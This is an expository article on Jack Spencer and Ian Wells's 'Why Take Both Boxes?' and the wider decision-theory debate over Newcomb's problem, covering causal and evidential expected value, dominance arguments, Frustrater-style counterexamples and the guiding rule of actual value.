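# Spencer and Wells's "Why Take Both Boxes?" and the debate over Newcomb's problem

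## Newcomb's problem and the standard argument for taking both boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given what one believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969, in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, or she may take both. Yesterday a predictor with an uncannily good record predicted her choice. If the prediction was that she would take only the opaque box, the predictor put the million in it; if the prediction was that she would take both, the predictor left it empty. The agent knows all of this. (In Nozick's version both boxes are opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008),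 in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that making one transparent eases the exposition and leaves the structure alone.)

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The standard argument for taking both boxes is that the million dollars is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so almost always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box one-boxing and taking both two-boxing, and use the same names for the views that rationality requires these choices.

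Nozick found that his friends and students split almost evenly over the problem, with each half thinking the other was "just being silly". The philosopher Jack Spencer quotes this remark in a review of a volume of essays on the problem. In the 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 who answered favored two boxes and 31% favored one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know it well enough. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one, according to a post titled *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

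Spencer and Ian Wells are both two-boxers. In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2017), they try to give two-boxing a better justification than the usual one.

### What an option is worth

In the framework Spencer and Wells use, every decision has an agent, a set of options and a set of possible outcomes. The agent has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and she values each outcome according to how much she wants it. In all the examples here, she cares only about money and cares about every dollar equally, so dollars can stand in for units of value.

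The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. If she is choosing among closed boxes, the actual value of choosing a box is the sum inside, whether or not she knows the amount. An agent who knows the actual values of her options should choose the option with the highest actual value. It is harder to say what she should choose when she doesn't know them.

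Spencer and Wells illustrate the difference between the objective ought and the rational ought with a case they call Boxes like Miners. An agent must choose among three opaque boxes. She knows that the middle one holds $9, and that one of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other nothing, but not which is which. In fact the $10 is on the right. She objectively ought to take the right-hand box, since the objective ought depends on actual value. But given what she believes and wants, she rationally ought to take the middle box. She can't tell the outer boxes apart, so each is worth $5 to her on average, and she would need to be more than 90% sure where the $10 was for it to make sense to choose that box instead.

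One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what an agent rationally ought to do. An agent who doesn't know the actual values of the options needs a substitute for them, usually an average over possible outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, which option has the higher average depends on how the outcomes are weighted.

The evidential expected value of an option A weights each outcome O by how likely it is given that the agent chooses A:

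EEV(A) = Σ C(O | A) × v(O)

The causal expected value weights each outcome by how likely it is that choosing A would bring it about:

CEV(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × v(O)

Both sums run over all the possible outcomes. C is the agent's credence and v(O) is the value she attaches to O. The expression A □→ O abbreviates the conditional "if she were to choose A, O would result". Spencer and Wells read this conditional as "non-backtracking", meaning that one asks what would follow from the choice while leaving the past as it was. One doesn't reason that if she had chosen otherwise, the predictor would have predicted otherwise. (In later work, such as Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*, the evidential quantity appears as V and the causal one as U. That version of U averages over hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the choice, instead of over conditionals, and in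 Newcomb's problem the answer is the same.)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should always maximize evidential expected value, and causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should always maximize causal expected value. Spencer and Wells think that causal expected value is the right guide in Newcomb's problem, but they reject CDT because they deny that it is the right guide in every case.

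Given that she takes only the opaque box, the agent is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw this and that the million is there, so the evidential expected value of one-boxing is about $1,000,000. Given that she takes both, she is nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, so the value of two-boxing is about $1,000. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected value even if the predictor is far from infallible. Schmidtz and Wright consider a predictor who is right 90% of the time and get $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. According to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column largely made up of Nozick's comments on letters from *Scientific American* readers, many of those readers calculated the break-even point and said they would take only the opaque box so long as the predictor's chance of being right was at least 0.5005.

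For the causal sum, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice cannot affect whether it is there, so the sum uses the same p for both options.

CEV(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

CEV(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected value exactly 1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever p is. For an agent who is 90% sure that the million is there, one-boxing has an expected value of 900,000 and two-boxing 901,000. For an agent who is 99% sure that the box is empty, the values are 10,000 and 11,000. The predictor's reliability may well affect p, but it can't affect the difference of 1,000.

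So EDT implies one-boxing and CDT implies two-boxing. Most people on both sides accept this pairing, but a few dissent. Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, also implies two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, on his view, the agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of her choice and of the prediction. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she already has whatever evidence the choice could give her about the prediction. Critics answer that an agent may not know her beliefs and desires that well, or may not know how they lead to her choice.

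But the pairing doesn't establish what the agent should do. Suppose a two-boxer argues that the agent should take both boxes because doing so maximizes causal expected value. A one-boxer will accept the arithmetic but reject the rule, since one-boxers typically reject CDT. Likewise, a one-boxer who appeals to evidential expected value relies on a rule that two-boxers typically reject. Spencer and Wells conclude that the two-boxer needs an independent argument, one that doesn't appeal to any kind of expected value.

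### Why plain dominance fails

Many two-boxers think they already have such an argument. The agent reasons that the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque box. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the opaque box. She does better with both in either case, so she should take both.

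Of the first 148 letters from the magazine's readers, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Many readers took the argument for taking both boxes to be a scheme to outwit the predictor, and objected that the predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick replied that they had misread the argument. The two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

The reasoning needs a general principle, but the obvious one, that it is never rational to choose a dominated option, is too strong. One option dominates another if the ways the world might be can be divided into states such that exactly one state obtains, each state is compatible with every option, and the first option gives a better result than the second in every state.

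Spencer and Wells test this with the Extortionist, a case they adapt from James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car. An extortionist, whom she has every reason to believe, promises to keep her windshield intact if she pays $10 and to smash it if she doesn't. A new windshield costs $1,000.

| | Windshield whole on return | Windshield broken on return |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Don't pay | $0 | −$1,000 |

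Not paying is $10 better in each column, so it dominates paying. Yet she obviously ought to pay. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on this, so both reject the plain dominance principle.

The table goes wrong because it holds the windshield's condition fixed while the choice varies. Suppose she refuses to pay and returns to a broken windshield, which leaves her down $1,000. If she had paid, the windshield would have been intact and she would have been down $10, not the $1,010 that the table lists for paying in the broken-windshield column. So an option can dominate another and still have the lower actual value.

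The principle therefore needs a restriction, and the debate is about which one. Some of Gardner's correspondents wanted to allow dominance reasoning only where the states are probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that the agent's choice is no evidence about which state obtains. This restriction blocks dominance reasoning in the Extortionist case, but it also blocks the argument for two-boxing, since the agent's choice is excellent evidence about what is in the opaque box.

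Nozick had considered this probabilistic restriction in 1969 and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers toward the scholarly life. T did not have the gene. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as a scholar whether or not he has the disease. Going to graduate school would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father is. Yet the restriction would bar the man from using dominance reasoning to choose graduate school. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the choice influences the states, not just whether it is evidence about them.

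I think it is fair to ask how far this carries over to the boxes.

Nozick warned that a parallel case can't settle the matter by itself, because whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers the parallel has to explain in some other way why one case is easier. In the story of the two fathers, if the man already knows that he would prefer to be a scholar, that preference is itself evidence of the gene, and it's not clear how much his choice adds. The case is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks that evidence alone is enough to block dominance reasoning.

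### The Causal Dominance Argument

Two-boxers therefore restrict the principle to states that the choice cannot affect. Spencer and Wells call a state causally act-independent if the agent knows she has no causal influence over whether it obtains. More formally, she knows, for each option A, that the state S obtains if and only if it would obtain were she to choose A. One option causally dominates another if it gives a better result in every member of a set of causally act-independent states.

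The moviegoer knows that her choice affects her windshield, so not paying does not causally dominate paying, and the absurd advice not to pay no longer follows. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that her choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box, so "the million is there" and "the box is empty" can both serve as states in a causal dominance argument.

The restriction also rules out a table whose states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", in which neither option dominates. In that table, two-boxing gives $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if not, while one-boxing gives $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if not. But the agent's choice affects which state obtains. Since the prediction has already been made, one option would make it correct and the other would make it mistaken. The states are therefore not causally act-independent,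 and the lack of dominance in this table is no objection to the argument for two-boxing.

With this in place the standard argument for two-boxing, the Causal Dominance Argument, is short:

(P1) If one option causally dominates another, it is not rationally permissible to choose the dominated option.

(P2) In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes causally dominates taking only the opaque box.

(C) Therefore, an agent facing Newcomb's problem is rationally required to take both boxes.

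The conclusion follows because she has only two options. David Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Joyce and Howard Sobel have defended two-boxing with similar arguments.

CDT entails P1. When the states are causally act-independent, the causal expected value of an option is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the agent's credence in that state. The weights are the same for every option, so an option that does worse than another in every state has a lower causal expected value. But P1 does not entail CDT, because it doesn't use probabilities and doesn't apply when neither option is better in every state. P1 looked like the independent argument two-boxers wanted because one can accept it without accepting the rest of CDT.

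A one-boxer can still ask why causation should matter so much, as Huw Price and Yang Liu do. Spencer suggests an answer based on actual value. If the agent's choice can't affect which state obtains, the actual state would have obtained whatever she chose, so comparing two options within that state is comparing their actual values. An option that causally dominates another therefore has the higher actual value, and an agent who knows of the dominance can work this out without knowing which state she is in. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Extortionist case, because there the agent's choice affects which state obtains.

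Spencer and Wells accept the link, P2, and the conclusion. They reject P1 because they think it is sometimes rational to choose a causally dominated option. They aim to keep two-boxing but replace the argument for it, using a principle that ties rational choice directly to actual value when actual value can guide the agent.

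## Cases in which a causally dominated option seems rational

### The Fire and the Dominating Fire

A firefighter is riding to a burning building with three doors. She doesn't know exactly where the residents are, so on the way she calculates the causal expected value of entering by each door and writes the results on a card: 0 for the left door, 9 for the middle and 10 for the right. When she arrives, the card is gone. She remembers that the middle door was 9, but not which outer door was 10 and which was 0. If she stops to recalculate, everyone inside will die.

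Spencer and Wells call this case the Fire, and they think the firefighter rationally ought to use the middle door. CDT implies that she ought to use the right-hand door, because her beliefs about the residents haven't changed and that door still has the highest causal expected value. The case resembles Boxes like Miners, except that she is uncertain about the causal expected values of her own options, not the contents of some boxes. Spencer and Wells suggest that she should average over this uncertainty too. If she has no idea which outer door had the causal expected value of 10, each outer door averages 5, and the middle door has the highest average, at 9.

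The Dominating Fire adds that the right-hand door causally dominates the other two and that the firefighter hasn't noticed. Suppose, for instance, that the residents could be spread through the building in two equally likely ways. The right-hand door would save 12 people in one case and 8 in the other, the middle door 11 and 7, and the left-hand door nobody in either. The averages are 10, 9 and 0, as on the card, and the right-hand door is better than the others in both cases. With a realistic number of possibilities, she would need time to compare them all, and she has none. Spencer and Wells think she should use the middle door, although it is causally dominated. If they are right, P1 is false.

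A defender of P1 can reply that it was meant only for ideal agents, who know all their own beliefs and desires and everything that logically follows from them. Some philosophers think decision theory applies only to such agents. Spencer and Wells disagree, but they also offer cases in which the agent is ideal.

### The Frustrater

In the Frustrater, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope contains $40, and the boxes contain $100 between them. Yesterday a reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her predicted her choice. If he expected her to take one of the boxes, he put the $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. She knows all this.

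| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think that she ought to take the envelope, since whichever box she takes will probably be empty. But CDT can never recommend the envelope. The two boxes add up to $100 in every column, so their causal expected values also add up to $100, whatever her credences are. At least one box must therefore have a causal expected value of $50 or more, while the envelope is worth only $40.

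The box with the higher causal expected value stops looking better once the agent supposes that she will take it. If she expects to take A, she has reason to think the money is in B, and if she then switches to B, she has reason to think it is in A. A problem is unstable if no option that maximizes causal expected value would still do so once the agent supposed that she would choose it. Spencer and Wells explain their verdict by saying that the agent lacks stable access to causal expected value, so it can't guide her.

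The story also works without a predictor. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry, which corresponds to the envelope. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which changes from day to day. The commuter thinks other commuters reason the same way, so choosing a highway is evidence that it will be the slow one.

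If the verdict is right, the Frustrater is a counterexample to CDT but not to P1. Neither box is better than the envelope in every column, so nothing causally dominates the envelope.

### The Semi-Frustrater

Spencer and Wells alter the case to get a counterexample to P1. The agent now presses either a white button or a black button, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of the same colour. One box holds $100 and the other nothing. The predictor again tried to put the $100 in the box she wouldn't choose, but he scanned only half of her brain. He predicts the colour correctly 90% of the time when she uses her right hand and only 50% of the time when she uses her left. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand.

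| | $100 is in the white box | $100 is in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Her choice can't move the money, so the columns are causally act-independent. For each button, using the right hand pays $5 more in both columns. Pressing white with the right hand therefore causally dominates pressing white with the left, and the same holds for black.

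Let p be her credence that the $100 is in the white box. The causal expected values for the white button are:

CEV(white, right) = 105p + 5(1 − p) = 100p + 5

CEV(white, left) = 100p

The values for the black button are calculated the same way, with 1 − p in place of p. If p is 0.5, each right-handed option is worth 55 and each left-handed option is worth 50. If p is 0.9, the four values, in the order of the table, are 95, 90, 15 and 10. Whatever p is, a right-handed option has the highest value.

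The evidential expected values favour using her left hand, which gives up $5 but makes her choice of colour unpredictable. If she presses a button with her right hand, there is a 90% chance that the predictor foresaw the colour, so she can expect 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15. With her left hand, she can expect 0.5 × $100 = $50.

Spencer and Wells think she ought to use her left hand and may press either button. This time she is an ideal agent who knows that both left-handed options are causally dominated, so restricting P1 to ideal agents can't save it. Spencer and Wells acknowledge that this is surprising. The rule against ever using a strictly dominated strategy is standard in game theory textbooks, and many decision theorists regard it as beyond dispute.

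A two-boxer might object that this looks like one-boxing again, since in both cases people who regularly choose the dominated option end up richer. Spencer and Wells answer that one-boxers are richer because there was more money in front of them, whereas everyone in the Semi-Frustrater chooses with the same $105 available. They put more weight on another difference. An agent in Newcomb's problem can be confident that she will take both boxes and also that doing so maximizes causal expected value. In the Semi-Frustrater, as soon as she is confident which button she will press, she is confident that the other one would be better.

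### The dominance principle that survives

P1 rules out any option that another option causally dominates. A weaker principle requires only that the agent choose an option that causally dominates all the others, when there is one. The Semi-Frustrater is not a counterexample to this weaker principle, because no option in it dominates all the others. Pressing white with the right hand dominates pressing white with the left, but it doesn't dominate pressing black with either hand, which pays more if the money is in the black box.

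Spencer and Wells argue that the weaker principle holds for every ideal agent. An agent who knows that one option causally dominates all the others knows that it has the highest actual value, whichever state she is in. If she supposes that she chooses that option, her credences about the states may change, but the payoffs don't, so she still knows that it is best.

The firefighter in the Dominating Fire can't reason this way because she doesn't know that one door dominates the others, so the weaker principle doesn't apply to her. It does apply to an ideal agent in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes dominates the only alternative.

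### Replies from causal decision theorists

One reply to the Frustrater is that the agent should toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, tossing it is worth $50 on average wherever the money is, which is more than the envelope contains. Spencer and Wells stipulate that she can't randomize, or that the predictor is good at detecting people who do and punishes them severely. Tossing a coin may be a good idea in other circumstances, but the agent in their case still has to choose among the three original options.

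Another reply splits the decision in two. The agent first decides whether to take the envelope or give it up, and chooses between the boxes only if she gives it up. CDT then recommends taking the envelope, because she expects that she would pick an empty box if she gave it up. Spencer and Wells respond that this is a different decision problem, and that the predictor might punish her for approaching it this way. Not every alleged counterexample to CDT can be split this way, either. In one by Andy Egan, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. He can only press or not press, so there is no earlier choice to separate out.

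Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept CDT's verdict. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer argues against this position without relying on intuitions about the envelope. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater and could get $40 for certain by taking the envelope. But if she knows that she always follows CDT, she knows that she would take a box instead. Because the Frustrater's predictions are almost perfect, she expects that box to be empty. She therefore values Room 2 at about nothing and chooses the $35.

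Spencer thinks no rational agent would have this preference. If she knows that some option in one decision would pay a certain sum, she should prefer that decision to one in which every option pays less. Spencer calls this the Guaranteed Principle. Having more options can't hurt someone who will choose well among them. Someone who knows that she would take a box in Room 2 is right to stay out, but on Spencer's view her mistake is being disposed to take a box.

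The argument doesn't depend on the general idea that a rational agent never passes up a sure gain over a series of choices. Spencer rejects that idea because he found another case in which two apparently rational choices add up to a sure loss. A causal decision theorist who thinks we should treat present and future choices differently may therefore also reject the Guaranteed Principle. But it is harder to explain why a perfectly rational agent should pay to avoid having an extra option.

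In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Toby Solomon (2025) instead explains the envelope's attraction by its safety. Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows an agent to give good but uncertain outcomes less weight than their probabilities. In Solomon's example, the weight is the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the predictor foresaw the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Either box offers a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100, so its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, while the envelope's is still 40.

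A causal decision theorist can then either accept this kind of risk aversion and take the envelope, or reject it as irrational and dismiss the intuition too. Solomon grants that, on the first response, taking the envelope is rational only for some credences and some attitudes to risk, whereas Spencer and Wells think rationality requires taking it.

This reply doesn't help with the Semi-Frustrater. Using the right hand adds $5 to every possible outcome, so it adds 5 to the risk-weighted value of pressing either button. At even credence, with the same squared weights, that value is 30 with the right hand and 25 with the left. A risk-averse follower of CDT still uses her right hand, so if the left hand is the rational choice, risk aversion can't be the reason.

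Another reply starts from the agent's evidence. From the predictor's record, she can infer how likely box A is to be empty if she takes it, but not the unconditional probability that it is empty, which CDT requires. If her evidence supports no precise credence, the boxes have no definite causal expected values, so CDT makes no recommendation for or against the envelope. She could try to work out the unconditional probability by predicting her own choice, but then she would be reasoning that she should take B because she will probably take A.

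For each precise credence she might have, one of the boxes beats the envelope, but which box does so depends on the credence. Since neither box beats the envelope on all of them, this objection does not defeat the reply. Spencer and Wells would have to reject the reply at the start, however, because they assume that every agent has precise credences.

But the reply also implies that CDT would give no recommendation in Newcomb's problem, where the evidence has the same gap. The natural repair is to rule out an option if some other option has a higher causal expected value on every possible credence. That restores two-boxing, but in the Semi-Frustrater it also rules out both left-handed options, since using the right hand is worth 5 more whatever the credence. So the reply may deal with the Frustrater, but with this repair it gives the verdict on the Semi-Frustrater that Spencer and Wells think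 is wrong.

### When removing an option changes the answer

Spencer and Wells's verdicts have an odd consequence for how options compare. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, illustrates it by removing the black option from the Semi-Frustrater, so that the agent can press only the white button, with either hand. Everything else is the same.

This is a Newcomb problem. Using the right hand pays $5 more wherever the $100 is, just as taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, but it is also evidence that the white box is empty. The evidential expected values are still 15 for the right hand and 50 for the left. Since using the right hand now dominates the only alternative, the weaker dominance principle requires it. So pressing white with the left hand is permissible when the black button is available and impermissible when it isn't, even though the agent wouldn't have pressed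 the black button in either case.

Spencer uses this to rule out a large class of theories. On these theories, the rational options are always those with the most of some quantity Q, and whether one option has more Q than another doesn't depend on which other options are available. In the full Semi-Frustrater, the left hand is permissible and the right hand isn't, so pressing white with the left hand must have more Q than pressing white with the right. Removing the black button wouldn't change that, so the left hand would be required in the reduced case, where the weaker dominance principle requires the right.

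Causal and evidential expected value are both quantities of this kind, as are most of the alternatives that decision theorists have proposed. Anyone who accepts both verdicts therefore can't say that rational choice always means maximizing one of these quantities. Spencer adds that the standard theorems used to justify expected value theories all assume that a permissible option stays permissible when others are removed, so accepting both verdicts would also mean giving up those theorems.

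Some theories do allow the answer to depend on the alternatives. On one version of ratificationism, an option is ratifiable if it would still maximize causal expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. The agent should choose the ratifiable option with the highest evidential expected value or, if no option is ratifiable, the option with the highest evidential expected value overall. Under this rule, the agent should two-box, take the envelope, and choose the left hand in the Semi-Frustrater but the right hand in the reduced version.

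Brian Skyrms devised a case with three shells that is a problem for the theory that a rational choice must be ratifiable. If the predictor foresaw the agent choosing shell J, J holds $1 and the others are empty. If he foresaw her choosing K or L, J is empty, the shell he foresaw holds $9, and the remaining one holds $10. Only J is ratifiable, so the theory requires her to choose J even if she is almost certain that she won't, and therefore almost certain that it is empty.

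### Newcomb Frustrater

In 2024, Rhys Borchert and Spencer combined the two problems in a single case. An agent may take box A, take box B, take an envelope for free, or pay $20 for the same envelope. The envelope starts with $40. If one predictor expected her to take a box, he put $200 in the other box. If he expected her to end up with the envelope, he put $100 in each box. A second predictor added $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expected her to pay. The table shows her net gain.

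| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted free envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope free | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Without the boxes, this is a Newcomb problem: taking the envelope for free is $20 better than paying for it, whatever the prediction, but people who pay tend to find more in it. Without the option of paying, it is the Frustrater with twice as much money in the boxes. Borchert and Spencer argue in *Newcomb, Frustrated* that anyone who thinks it rational to two-box in the original problem and to choose the envelope in the Frustrater should also think it rational to take the free envelope here. Paying would repeat the one-boxer's mistake, and taking a box would mean choosing something the predictor has tried to leave empty.

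If the predictors are perfect, the evidential expected values are 0 for either box, 40 for the free envelope and 60 for paying. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends a box, because the better box's causal expected value is always at least 60 higher than the free envelope's.

Someone who is torn between the two theories might maximize a weighted average, with weight α on evidential expected value and 1 − α on causal expected value. No value of α selects the free envelope. Paying is 20 better than the free envelope evidentially and 20 worse causally, so the free envelope can match it only if α is at most 0.5. The free envelope is 40 better than either box evidentially, but the better box is at least 60 better causally. The free envelope can match that box only if 40α is at least 60(1 − α), so α must be at least 0.6.

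Dmitri Gallow's theory, designed partly to recommend both two-boxing and the envelope in the Frustrater, doesn't select the free envelope either. It compares options in pairs, evaluating each from the standpoint of someone who plans to choose it. If the agent plans to take box A, she expects to do $40 worse than with the free envelope. If she plans to take the envelope, she expects to do $60 worse than with box A. The second shortfall is larger, so the theory favours the box.

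In the original Frustrater the corresponding shortfalls are $40 and $10, and Gallow's theory favours the envelope. Doubling the money in the boxes reverses the recommendation, even without the option of paying. Borchert and Spencer find this implausible because the predictor is just as likely to have left the chosen box empty.

Spencer's own theory, which uses different kinds of expected value in different decisions, recommends paying. But Borchert and Spencer describe a variant in which one predictor fills the envelope and the other fills the boxes, with all the amounts in the table unchanged. In that variant, the theory recommends taking the envelope free. It is hard to see why the agent should pay $20 in one case and not the other when the only difference is which predictor put the money where.

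## The Objective Argument and the evidentialist replies

Spencer and Wells attribute all the counterexamples to CDT to the inability of causal expected value to guide the agent. Their own argument for two-boxing, by contrast, starts from a situation in which actual value can guide her, so they need an account of when a quantity can guide a choice.

### Stable access

Spencer and Wells reject the usual view that a quantity can guide an agent if and only if it depends only on her beliefs and desires. That view implies that the two expected values can always guide her and that actual value never can, because actual value also depends on facts such as the contents of a closed box. They argue that the firefighter's causal expected values depend only on her beliefs and desires but can't guide her once she has lost the card. They also argue that actual value can guide someone choosing among transparent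 boxes, since she can simply take the one with the most money.

Spencer and Wells say that an agent has access to a quantity if she is in a position to know of some option that it maximizes that quantity. She is in a position to know something if nothing prevents her from knowing it. Her access is stable if she would still be in a position to know that the option maximizes the quantity after updating her credences on the supposition that she chooses it.

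The supposition matters because an agent who chooses by a quantity must be able to know both which option she will choose and that it maximizes the quantity. Without stable access, she can't know both, because either her choice surprises her or she expects to choose something that doesn't maximize the quantity.

Spencer and Wells devised a case, Unstable Boxes like Miners, in which an agent has only unstable access to actual value. There are four boxes in a row. The two middle boxes are transparent and hold $9 each. The two outside boxes are opaque, and a reliable predictor put $10 in the one on the side opposite the agent's predicted choice.

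| | Predicted a left-hand box | Predicted a right-hand box |
|---|---|---|
| Outside left | $0 | $10 |
| Middle left | $9 | $9 |
| Middle right | $9 | $9 |
| Outside right | $10 | $0 |

The agent expects to take the middle-left box. She correctly infers that the $10 is in the outside-right box, and if the predictor is reliable enough, she knows that this box is her best option. But if she supposes that she takes it, she has to conclude that the predictor probably foresaw this and left it empty. Spencer and Wells think she ought to take one of the middle boxes, and that she may take either. So even an agent who knows which option has the highest actual value may be rationally required to choose another.

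### The guiding rule of actual value

Nobody thinks that agents must always maximize actual value, since they often can't tell which option does so. Spencer and Wells propose a restricted rule, the guiding rule of actual value, under which an agent with stable access to actual value is rationally required to maximize it. They also accept the corresponding rule for causal expected value. Neither rule applies when the agent lacks stable access to the relevant quantity.

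Skyrms's case of the three shells separates this view from ratificationism, which looks similar. Suppose the agent is 2% sure that she will choose J, the only ratifiable shell, and 49% sure of each of the other two, K and L. Ratificationism still requires her to choose J, even though J has a causal expected value of $0.02 and K and L have causal expected values of $9.31 each.

The guiding rule for causal expected value requires J only if J already looks best. If the agent divides the rest of her credence evenly between K and L, J looks best once she is a little over 90% sure that she will choose it. Below that point, the rule doesn't apply. Spencer and Wells think the ratificationist's mistake is to treat ratifiability as infinitely valuable. On their view, stability adds nothing to an option's value and only determines which quantity is relevant to the choice.

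The guiding rule of actual value supplies the first premise of the Objective Argument:

(P1) An agent is rationally required to choose an option if she is stably in a position to know that its actual value is higher than that of every other option.

(P2) An agent facing Newcomb's problem is stably in a position to know this of taking both boxes.

(C) Therefore, an agent facing Newcomb's problem is rationally required to take both boxes.

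P2 doesn't require her to know how much she would get. She can't tell whether the two boxes together hold $1,000 or $1,001,000, but she knows that they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. If she supposes that she takes both, she becomes almost certain that the opaque box is empty, but the difference is still $1,000.

The agent in Newcomb's problem still relies on causal dominance to know that two-boxing is best. But the Semi-Frustrater, a counterexample to the old dominance principle, doesn't refute P1, because the agent there doesn't stably know which of her four options is best.

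When actual value can't guide the agent, Spencer holds that she should use the best quantity that can. If some option stably maximizes causal expected value, she should use causal expected value. If none does, she should leave more and more of the recent past out of the hypotheses she averages over until some option stably maximizes the result. In the Frustrater, this means going back to before the prediction and taking the envelope.

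### Is knowledge enough?

In 2023 Spencer defended a principle close to P1, that an agent may choose an option if she knows that she will choose it and knows that it is better than every other. Gallow offers a counterexample in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*. Casey must take envelope c or envelope d. His fairy godmother put $1 in c if she predicted he would take c, or a much larger sum in d if she predicted he would take d, and left the other envelope empty. He is certain that she predicted correctly.

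Suppose the larger sum is $1,000, and Casey is 99.9% sure he will take c and does in fact take it. Gallow thinks Casey can know that he will take c, and can then work out that c holds $1 and d holds nothing. But the causal expected value of c is 0.999 × $1, or $0.999, and that of d is 0.001 × $1,000, or $1. CDT therefore requires him to take d, even though he knows it holds less.

If Gallow is right about what Casey knows, Spencer and Wells have a problem, because both of their guiding rules apply and Casey can't satisfy both. He has stable access to actual value, which favours c, and to causal expected value, which favours d and would favour it far more on the supposition that he takes it.

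Spencer responds by denying that anyone can know that one option is better than another when the other has the higher expected value. Gallow replies with an analogy about height. Suppose you know that Grant is six feet tall and are almost certain that Emilia is five feet tall, but there is a minute chance that a growth ray has made her gigantic. If she would be gigantic enough, her expected height is greater than Grant's, yet you can still know that Grant is taller.

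A two-boxer could avoid the dispute by replacing knowledge in P1 with certainty. As philosophers usually describe Newcomb's problem, the agent is certain that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box. This certainty is automatically stable, since supposing that she makes a choice she considers possible can't undermine it. But the argument then no longer covers an agent who is merely very confident that her choice doesn't affect the opaque box. For such an agent, one-boxing has the higher causal expected value if she gives more than a 0.1% chance to the hypothesis that taking one box would put the million there and taking both would remove it, and otherwise thinks her choice has no effect.

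### What a one-boxer can deny

Spencer and Wells derive P1 from a more general principle, Objective Guidance. According to this principle, some quantity makes options objectively right, and if that quantity can guide the agent, she may rationally choose only options that maximize it. They get P1 by adding that the quantity is actual value and that it can guide the agent just when she has stable access to it.

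A one-boxer might reject Objective Guidance itself. It seems plausible because an agent who can follow perfect advice has no obvious reason to follow anything else. But Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, describe a case in which knowing what one objectively ought to do doesn't settle what one rationally ought to do. A flood threatens a hundred miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither kills ten. The rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B, from which it seems to follow that she objectively ought to block a shaft. But she rationally ought to block neither.

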